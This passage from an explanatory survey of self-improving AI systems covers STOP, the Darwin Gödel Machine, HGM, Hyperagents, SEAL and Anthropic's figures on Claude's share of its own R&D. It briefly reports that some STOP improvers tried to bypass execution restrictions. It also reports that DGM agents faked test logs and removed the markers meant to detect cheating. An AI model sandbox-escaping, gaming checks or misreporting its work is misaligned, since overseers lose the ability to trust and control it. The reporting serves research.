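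Zelikman and colleagues saw that the proposals tended to become less creative and smaller in scale over the rounds, with later ones mostly refining an existing idea, for example by adding a cache. There were exceptions. In one run of ten rounds, the first change adjusted the temperature as the budget ran down, and the second stopped the search when it was no longer making progress. A more ambitious change came only in the seventh round, when GPT-4 added a strategy that switched at random between exploring new ideas and refining good ones.

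### How much depends on the language model

With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, the same procedure lowered the average score. The researchers used 25 runs instead of five, and only 12 percent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 percent. Yet GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65 percent to 61, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a small neural network. GPT-3.5 was therefore good enough at the parity task but not at revising the improver. Its ideas were often sensible, but it implemented them incorrectly or too simply. When most of its proposals made results worse, STOP could select an improver that returned its input unchanged, which prevented further improvement. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

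More recent results also suggest that giving a model more control over its own improvement helps only if the model is good enough to use it. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) compared a fixed procedure for improving an agent's written skills with one in which the model decides for itself what evidence to collect, what to revise and when to stop. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 65.3 percent when it organised the process itself and 61.3 percent with the fixed procedure. The weaker Qwen3.5-27B did better with the fixed procedure, scoring 58.9 percent compared with 49.2 percent when it organised the process itself. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, could not produce a single valid action without the fixed procedure.

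Strong models can still improve with a better scaffold. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, six frontier models revised their own scaffolds and judged the revisions themselves. All six improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 7.3 points on average, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had started above 83 percent.

Whether a frozen model sets a ceiling is a separate question. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more, but don't make them more dexterous. If V₀ is the initial quality of the work, V\* the best that the frozen model can reach with any scaffold it can build, and ηₜ the gain in round t, then

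η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V\* − V₀

If a system starts at 61 percent and its ceiling is 80, its future gains cannot total more than 19 points, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Before that, a new tool could still produce a sudden jump. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the ceiling exists and that scaffold changes can extend what a model can reach. They propose testing the second assumption by keeping the model fixed while adding one ability at a time to the scaffold, but they did not run the experiment.

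STOP's results cannot show where GPT-4's limits lie, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains on any one task would have to shrink even if the model improved too. An improver written in Python can also do things that GPT-4 cannot do by itself, such as train another network. The frozen model limits which programs STOP is likely to find, but it does not limit which programs Python can express.

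### The case for and against

STOP satisfies the self-rewriting part of Schmidhuber's definition more directly than AlphaEvolve, which can change only the wording of its own prompts. STOP's improver is written in a universal language and can replace its prompt, its search strategy and its way of choosing between candidates, then use the replacements in the next round. One change clearly alters how the system makes the next, so the answer to the fourth question is yes. Xie (2026) sets a similar condition in *Dalek*, where a machine can be credited with its own improvement only if the rules for producing a successor are heritable. In STOP, most of these rules are in the code that each improver passes on.

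A fixed component does not rule STOP out, since Schmidhuber's 1994 learner also had basic instructions that it could not change. But those instructions did little more than arithmetic, jumps and changes to probabilities. GPT-4's training had covered genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, and GPT-4 wrote the code that applied them to STOP. Much of STOP's ability to improve an improver is therefore in GPT-4's weights, which STOP cannot change. The failures with GPT-3.5 are the best evidence, because the researchers changed only the model.

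The definition also requires a framework in which only useful changes survive. STOP does not meet this requirement, for a reason unrelated to the frozen model. The outer loop installs whatever the current improver returns without checking that it is better than its predecessor. Any such check has to be in the improver's own code, where the next rewrite may remove it. The improver from the transfer test returns the best of its new candidates even if all of them are worse than the original. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that a bad revision can lead to further deterioration. The success-story algorithm would undo such a revision once reward slowed down.

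The improver cannot change the meta-utility, but a fixed evaluator can still have faults. An early version of the parity test reported accuracies above 1,000 percent when a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format. A small share of the improvers GPT-4 proposed also tried to bypass restrictions on how their code ran.

Adding an acceptance rule would be fairly simple. The outer loop could test each new improver and its predecessor on the same fresh tasks and keep the old one unless the new one did clearly better. STOP would then meet both parts of the definition for its scaffold, though it would need more calls to the model. Its ideas for new improvers would still come from a model that doesn't learn between rounds.

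## How close do coding agents that edit themselves come?

STOP rewrote a short program whose only purpose was to improve other programs. For a coding agent, editing its own code is an ordinary programming task, so the same skill might help it both do its work and improve itself. The best-known system built on this idea is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on test results instead of proofs.

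### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple agent written in Python around a frozen model. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round works as follows:

1. The outer program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
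2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one new feature that should make the parent a better programmer in general.
3. The parent receives this description like any other programming task and adds the feature to its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
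5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

One of DGM's changes let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. An agent with this tool can use it when it next edits itself. The answer to the fourth question is therefore yes, because one change can affect how the system makes the next.

The choice of parent follows a formula. If an agent has solved a share α of its benchmark tasks and has n working children, its weight is

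w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the highest score but has already had several children, so B is the most likely parent, though C still has a chance. Letting lower-scoring agents become parents helped in practice, because the best agent in one run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

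DGM therefore keeps an agent weakened by a bad change in case it leads to something better, but mostly chooses other agents as parents. The success-story algorithm instead undoes a change once reward slows down.

### What the gains depend on

After 80 rounds, DGM had raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, its best agent solved 30.7 percent of tasks, up from 14.2 percent for the initial agent. Besides the better editing tool, DGM had added a check that rejected empty repairs and repairs that changed only test files. It had also added a procedure for attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best result. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

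Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

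With the improver held fixed, so that the initial agent made every edit, DGM gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Almost two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain therefore did not require self-modification. Letting the improved agents do the editing added 11 points. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point difference between it and the fixed-improver version is unlikely to be just luck.

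The improved agents were also less likely to produce children that could not edit code. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the initial agent made every edit. But the full system cost more than twice as much as the runs without self-modification or without the archive, which cost about $10,000 each. The better agents were also more expensive to run than the initial one.

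Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent, while the initial agent scored 19.0 percent. The same agent solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the initial agent, although DGM had never used Polyglot to develop it. The agent that DGM developed on Polyglot, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini during testing, carried over less well. With either of two Claude models, it beat the initial agent by only about one point.

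DGM's agents cannot change many parts of the improvement procedure, including the archive, how the outer program picks parents, o1's instructions, the benchmark and the weights of any model. The diagnosis in step 2, which they also cannot change, is especially important because it determines what each agent tries to improve. o1 could also see the benchmark's private tests, which the coding agents could not. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised solutions.

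A fixed evaluator did not prevent cheating. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of successful tests it had never run. The agent later read the log and treated its changes as tested. When the researchers rewarded DGM for fixing this problem, some agents did so, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the problem, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers discovered this by checking the record of code changes.

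### A high-scoring agent may be a poor ancestor

DGM assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this by comparing each agent's score, which DGM uses to choose parents, with the best result among that agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stopped improving, and weaker agents sometimes had better descendants.

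The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is called *clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP:

CMP(T, a) = E[U(a\*)]

Here T is the current tree of agents, and a is the agent being assessed. The agent a\* is the one the search would finally select as the best in a's clade, which consists of a and its descendants. U is the share of tasks that a\* can solve, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. CMP therefore measures the expected performance of the agent finally selected from a's clade, rather than a's current performance.

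HGM cannot know the future, so it estimates CMP from the tests that the clade has taken so far:

estimated CMP = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose an initial agent has two children, A and B, each with two children of its own:

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Tests passed in its clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Initial agent | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 0.50 |
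| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| A2 | A | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| B | Initial agent | 4 of 10 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| B2 | B | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |

A did better than B on its own tests, but A's children did worse than A and B's children did better than B. The estimate therefore ranks B above A as a parent for further versions, and B2 above both. The estimate is an average, whereas the definition concerns the best agent in the clade. HGM narrows this difference by giving more tests to agents that do well, such as B2, so their results count for more in the average.

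HGM draws a random value for each agent from the range that the test results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests has a wide range, so it is sometimes picked even when another agent has a higher estimate. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows the ranges and concentrates on the strongest candidates.

DGM tests each child as soon as it creates it, but HGM decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one again. HGM can therefore stop testing a child that fails its first few tasks. It creates a new agent only when the tree has no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

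### What the theorem about the Gödel machine assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP values could implement a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, so the system earns no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, and an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
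- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

In this setting, a Gödel machine takes a parent, a child and the remaining budget as input, and accepts the child if doing so would lead to a better final agent on average. The true CMP values determine whether it would, so the machine can decide without a proof.

The assumptions remove much of what made the original machine difficult to build. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life, loses reward while it searches for proofs and cannot repeat a trial under identical conditions. The theorem also requires the true CMP values, which depend on how the rest of the search will turn out. HGM only estimates them from past tests, and the theorem does not guarantee that a system using these estimates will make the same choices as a Gödel machine.

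The estimate nevertheless correlated more strongly than DGM's with the best results among an agent's descendants, at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues calculated these figures without the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the result it was supposed to predict.

A high CMP doesn't show that an agent is good at modifying agents. Each child inherits most of its parent's code, so a parent with a useful tool can have strong descendants even if it is no better than other agents at modifying code. Researchers could test this skill separately by having agents from different clades modify the same third agent and comparing the results.

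### How HGM performed

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and SICA, another self-editing coding agent. They gave each system the same initial agent and up to 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

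HGM leads DGM by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, so its saving in computing time is the clearer result. Part of that saving comes from engineering, because HGM creates and tests agents in parallel without waiting for each round to finish.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests, HGM used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the tasks HGM had already used. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the initial agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system using the same model. The gain therefore carried over to new tasks, where the agent did about as well as the human-designed one.

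Like DGM, HGM leaves the models' weights fixed, and people wrote its rules for choosing parents and allocating tests. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the method to weights. *Harness-S* (2026) describes one way to transfer gains from scaffolds into weights. Several scaffolds help a model solve tasks it would otherwise fail, and training then teaches the model to solve them without that help. This is still an external learning loop because the training method and the scaffolds stay fixed.

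### Making the modifier editable

*Gödel Agent* (2024) had already presented an agent that could change its own logic in pursuit of a general objective. According to Ren and colleagues, it does this by *monkey patching*, or replacing parts of a program while it is running. The agent can therefore alter the routine that makes its changes without first producing a separate child.

The experiments in the Gödel Agent paper were meant to show that an agent could edit its own code, not to measure whether it became better at improving itself. The paper also raises a problem that could affect any such system. As an agent makes itself more complicated, it may need more intelligence to understand its own code. A system that could modify all of itself at first might later lose that ability.

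DGM's most important fixed part was o1's diagnosis of what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed it. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent, which can read the code and earlier test results, decides what to change and can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. The experiments kept DGM's archive, so the system is called DGM-H.

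On Polyglot, DGM-H improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, which is close to DGM's gain even though DGM-H was not designed specifically for coding. The researchers then applied it to two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians from five runs on tasks kept out of the search, and higher is better.

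| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| DGM, designed for coding | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM, with instructions rewritten by people for each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.71 | 0.372 |

DGM's fixed diagnosis was therefore a serious limitation outside coding. People could overcome it by customising DGM with new instructions, but DGM-H did at least as well without them. DGM-H's advantage over the version with a fixed meta agent was statistically significant, though its advantage over the customised DGM was not.

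The scores of zero exaggerate the difference in ability. The initial agent scored 0 on paper decisions because it did not give its answers in the required format, and some of DGM-H's early progress came from fixing that fault. The robot task better shows how much it helped to edit the meta agent, since the version with a fixed meta agent made real progress there too.

People still wrote the outer loop of DGM-H. They chose the tasks, the rules for testing agents and the method of selecting parents. The models' weights stayed frozen. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues also let the system change how it selected parents, but they kept the selection method fixed in the main experiments so that any gains would come from changes to the hyperagents.

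### Does a better modifier help with new work?

If DGM-H had become better at making improvements, its meta agent should also help in a field it had never worked in. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents developed on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and had them grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it modify the task agent for 50 rounds. They also transferred the two agents separately to see which one was responsible for any gain.

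| What they transferred | Median gain in grading score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a rising benchmark score, because the old and new meta agents started with the same task agent, had the same number of rounds and worked in a field that was new to both. Meta agents from the customised DGM, tested in a similar way with DGM's own method, produced no median gain.

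The transferred hyperagents had written code to record scores across versions and identify changes that made results worse. They also kept notes on why earlier attempts had failed. In one note from the paper-decision task, the system recorded that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, and planned to combine their strengths. A later version overcorrected and accepted 94 percent of papers, and the system proposed a correction in its next note. Such records can help with almost any task, which probably explains why the benefit carried over to mathematics.

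However, the test compared the new meta agent with a very weak one. The initial task agent scored 0 in mathematics too, again because of the format of its answers, and the initial meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. The new meta agent did much better, but the test doesn't show how it would compare with a competent modifier written by people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements build on each other by letting new and transferred hyperagents modify themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. The transferred ones reached a median score of 0.64 and the new ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the earlier test, the transferred meta agents had reached 0.63 after only 50 rounds, without modifying themselves. Earlier experience seems to have given the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it improved the final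 result.

### Would more attempts have worked as well?

A revised scaffold may score higher just because the system had more tries at the benchmark. Wang and colleagues' study of scaffold evolution, in which several attempts with the original scaffold beat a revised one on Terminal-Bench, was designed to test this. They used three models and a budget of five attempts per task, and they started with a minimal scaffold that had only a tool for running commands. They compared four ways of spending the budget:

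- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the original scaffold.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the scaffold but shows the model a summary of its previous attempt.
- *Harness evolution* revises one scaffold that all the tasks share.
- *Harness scaling* revises the scaffold separately for each task.

When all the methods could use the benchmark's tests as feedback, at least one of the five attempts succeeded on the following shares of tasks:

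| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sequential refinement | 87.1% |
| Harness scaling | 85.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0% |
| Harness evolution | 79.0% |

With one attempt per task, the agent solved 67.6 percent of tasks using the original scaffold and 69.7 percent after harness evolution. Most of harness evolution's apparent gain therefore came from the extra attempts rather than a better scaffold.

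A shared scaffold could still be worth developing if it worked on new tasks, because it would reduce the number of attempts needed. For 1,000 future tasks, parallel sampling with five attempts per task would need 5,000 attempts. Five rounds of revision on 45 training tasks would take 225 attempts, after which the agent could try each new task once, for a total of 1,225. Wang and colleagues revised scaffolds on 45 tasks, used another 10 to select the best scaffold and tested that scaffold on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after revision. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4.

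The study did not test DGM, HGM or Hyperagents. It used a different method, with five rounds instead of DGM's 80, and its models already solved most of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may reflect the models' own limits, and that a simple scaffold may be enough for Terminal-Bench. A scaffold could make more difference in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. There, they found that Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 with a fixed scaffold to 59.3 when the agent could revise its memory, and to 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. However, the agent revised the scaffold separately for each game, so these results don't show that a scaffold improved for one game would help with others.

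*Harness-Delta Attribution* found a similar problem with other methods and benchmarks. In 14 of 16 settings, scaffolds selected with separate validation tasks gained less on new tasks than the best scaffolds had gained on the tasks used for the search. In one case, extra computation accounted for 75 percent of the apparent improvement. But on SWE-bench, more of the gain remained after correcting for overfitting and extra computation. This fits the evidence that DGM and HGM found scaffolds that work beyond their training tasks, although the original gains of both systems were measured without giving the initial agent an equal computing budget.

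*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and improves code for AI research tasks. The outer loop rewrites that agent to make its research more efficient. To limit overfitting, it accepts a new version only if that version does better on data the agent has never seen. In one eight-day run without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements. The resulting agents matched or beat a baseline that people had developed over two years, including on benchmarks not used in the search.

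This is good evidence that automatic revision can produce a useful scaffold. But *Compile Once, Run Cheap* groups AIDE² with systems that revise an agent while the system writing the revisions stays fixed. If the outer agent never changes, all seven improvements come from the same improver, and AIDE² has an external learning loop even though the agent it improves does AI research.

### Which links of recursion have the systems shown?

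Luo and colleagues' first link requires experience from earlier revisions to make the improver better at handling new failures. The second requires the better improver to use what it has learned to improve itself again. The evidence differs considerably between the systems:

| System | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Possible, but not isolated | Possible, but not isolated |
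| DGM | Indirect evidence from the fixed-improver control | Indirect evidence from the same control |
| HGM | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| Hyperagents | Supported by the transfer to mathematics | Some indirect evidence, but no controlled result |
| AIDE² | Not shown if the outer agent is fixed | Not shown if the outer agent is fixed |

Control experiments that kept the modifier fixed in DGM and Hyperagents show that revising it helped, but they don't show why. An improved agent might make better edits because it learned something from earlier revisions, or because a lucky change gave it a better tool.

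Whether Hyperagents supports the first link also depends on how "improver" is defined. Luo and colleagues use the term narrowly and count a component that edits an agent's task skills as only part of the learning procedure. In that sense, the transfer test shows that DGM-H produced a better learning procedure, which isn't enough to support the first link. The test does support it under the broader definition used for coding agents, where one component edits both the agent and itself.

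A modest extension of the Hyperagents experiment could test the second link. Researchers could apply the frozen-knowledge control to a transferred meta agent by letting one copy revise itself with its notes and tracking code and another without them. These are ordinary files, so they are easy to withhold. Researchers would then freeze the original and both revised versions and have each improve the same task agent in another new field.

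## Does it count when models help train their successors?

The self-editing coding agents can change everything around their model but not the model itself. Other systems change the model's weights, and some let the model influence its own training. At the largest AI companies, finished models also help build their successors. A system that changes weights is recursive in Schmidhuber's sense only if it can also change how it learns.

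### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method that trains a language model to write instructions for updating its own weights. These instructions, called *self-edits*, contain training examples and can also include settings for the training run.

Suppose a shop's new terms state that orders under $50 carry a $4 delivery charge. Training a model on that one sentence may teach it to repeat the sentence but not to use it. SEAL works as follows:

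1. The model reads the terms and writes several self-edits. One contains the examples "a $30 order costs $34 with delivery" and "a $60 order has no delivery charge".
2. A fixed training procedure applies each self-edit to a separate copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions such as "how much is delivery on a $45 order?" without seeing the terms.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the original model to write more self-edits like those whose copies answered best.

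The researchers tested SEAL on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. After training directly on a passage, the model answered 33.5 percent of the questions about it. Training on examples the model had written raised this to 39.7 percent before reinforcement learning and 47.0 percent afterwards. The 47.0 percent was slightly higher than the score from training on examples written by GPT-4.1. About half of the total gain therefore came from learning to write better examples.

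This skill carries over to new passages, so one change does affect how the model makes later changes. But the reinforcement learning algorithm produces the skill, and the model cannot edit that algorithm. Once this training ends, nothing makes the model's self-edits better, no matter how many more passages it absorbs.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the scaffold. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings because the full range of programs is too large to search and test. A fixed procedure, the update operator, then turns the data into new weights.

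### Models that set their own problems

In *self-play*, a model generates its own tasks or opponents. Programs for backgammon and Go learned this way, by playing against themselves. Chen and colleagues' survey also covers "zero-data" methods for language models, which start with a trained model and no existing collection of problems.

A typical version gives one model two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program to find the correct output, and the model, now as the solver, tries to predict that output without running anything. The solver earns a reward for each correct prediction. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, one common rule gives the proposer

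reward = 1 − p if p is greater than 0, and 0 if p = 0

The proposer earns no reward for a problem that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none. It earns 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two. As the solver improves, old problems stop earning the proposer rewards, so it has to write harder ones.

The model controls part of its own learning procedure because it chooses what to practise, and it gets better at choosing. A person still wrote the reward rule, and a fixed reinforcement learning algorithm turns rewards into weight changes. The rule measures difficulty rather than how much the solver learns, so the proposer may earn a high reward for a program that multiplies two 12-digit numbers even if the solver learns very little from it. The proposer cannot replace the rule with a better one.

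### Optimisers that train one another

In SEAL and self-play, the rule for adjusting weights, called an *optimiser*, stays fixed. The simplest optimiser is plain gradient descent, which follows a fixed formula. A *learned optimiser* replaces this formula with a small neural network that receives information about the error and outputs the change to make to the weights.

The small network has weights of its own, so something has to train it, usually an optimiser that people designed. Metz and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed that hand-designed optimiser. They started with a population of learned optimisers with random weights and used them to train one another. The two updates have the same form:

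w′ = w + f(g; φ)

φ′ = φ + f(h; ψ)

The first line changes the weights w of an ordinary model, where f is the learned optimiser, φ its weights and g the information about the model's error. The second changes φ, where h describes how well the optimiser trained models and ψ is the weights of a learned optimiser from the same population. Once an optimiser has improved, its weights can serve as ψ, and it can train others faster.

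Metz and colleagues observed this feedback. Progress was slow at first because random optimisers are bad at training, but it sped up as the optimisers got better at training themselves. The answer to the fourth question is clearly yes, because an improvement in the rule for changing weights affects how the system next changes that rule. This matches the strict sense more closely than SEAL or self-play does.

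The optimisers could not change *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. This procedure serves as the acceptance rule that Schmidhuber's definition requires. The researchers also chose the training tasks and the form of the small network. An optimiser of this kind controls only the weight updates. It cannot collect different data or pursue a different objective, so it has much less freedom than a learner written in a universal language. Like the self-referential weight matrix, it shows that a network can control more of its own training than usual, within limits that people set.

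### Retraining a model on its own workflows

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, MASS, alternates between improving a *workflow*, which describes how several copies of a model divide up a task, and improving the model. A workflow for the faulty billing program might have one copy list the possible causes, two copies write separate repairs and a fourth compare them. Each generation has two stages:

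1. With its weights fixed, the model proposes workflows for a task, carries them out and judges them in pairs. It keeps the winner and compares it with the next candidate.
2. The model works through tasks using the workflows it kept and selects the best records of its own work. Fine-tuning on those records produces the next generation's model, which takes over as worker, designer and judge.

A rise in test scores would not show whether the new model designs better workflows or just carries them out better. An experimenter could separate the two by having one model execute workflows designed by an older and a newer generation. If the newer generation's workflows performed better in most comparisons, the new model would be the better designer.

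MASS is recursive in structure because the retrained model designs the next generation's workflows. The answer to the fourth question is therefore yes, and in this case the change passes through the weights. Luo and colleagues' first link would also require evidence that experience with earlier workflows had made the model a better designer, since fine-tuning on the same tasks without any workflows might have done so too. The second link would require the model to produce a still better successor because it had become a better designer.

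MASS can also reinforce its own mistakes, because the model judges its own workflows and is then fine-tuned on the ones it preferred. If it mistakenly favours long discussions between copies of itself, its successor may learn both to hold such discussions and to rate them highly. The two-stage procedure and the fine-tuning algorithm stay the same in every generation.

### Changing both weights and scaffold

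*SIA* (2026) improves an agent's scaffold until further edits stop helping, then updates the weights. The paper contrasts this with Hyperagents, which leaves the weights alone but can rewrite the rules by which it edits its scaffold. SIA changes more of the agent, and so has a longer answer to the first of the four questions, but this does not make it more recursive. Hyperagents has the better answer to the last question because it has more control over how it makes changes.

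*RSIFlow* (2026) combines the two approaches by splitting the system into a task agent and a meta-agent. Everything about the task agent can change, including its weights. The meta-agent decides which part to improve and learns from the results, but its weights stay fixed, so it can learn only by revising the text and code of its own scaffold.

In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) point out that a scaffold built for one model may not suit its successor. For example, an instruction to check every file twice could help an error-prone model but needlessly slow down a more accurate one. They therefore propose a cycle of building scaffolds, using the results to train the model, and rebuilding the scaffolds for the new model. Their experiments covered the scaffold-building stage and produced 438 training records from 200 attempts. They call the cycle a bounded form of recursive improvement because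 the tasks, goals and tests come from outside.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

In AI companies, a model can help with nearly every stage of building its successor. But doing research does not automatically change the system that does it. *SIA* makes this distinction about The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers while its own scaffold stays fixed. A finding affects the system only if someone or something uses it to build the next version.

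Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this work. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay Axios covered on 4 June (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026), the company reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. That figure is the share of lines entering the production codebase that company records attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code that never reach that codebase.

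The other main figure, that Claude leads 26 percent of AI research and development, comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. It rests on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group that has also listed over sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

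| Level | Who does the work | Anthropic's result for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February |
| AL5, autonomous | AI finds the problem, develops and tests a solution and deploys it with no human involvement | None of the areas measured |

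The code figure and the index can differ widely. Suppose a researcher decides to test a new training schedule and guides Claude through it step by step. Claude may write all 300 lines of code, but the task reaches only AL3. If Claude instead investigates a crashed training run from a one-sentence request and fixes it by changing one line, the task reaches AL4 but adds almost nothing to the code figure.

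Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so it depends on how well those records describe who did what. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Neither figure measures how much a task matters. A person who spends ten minutes deciding which of five training methods to use may affect the next model more than Claude does in a week of debugging.

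### How well models choose what to do

Anthropic's essay also describes a test of research ability that the company runs before each release. It gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speedup is partly due to how slow the starting program was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

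People set the goal and the measure of success in that test. To study judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, versus 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

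The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models could therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes but seldom on good decisions.

Anthropic's most ambitious test gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

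share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

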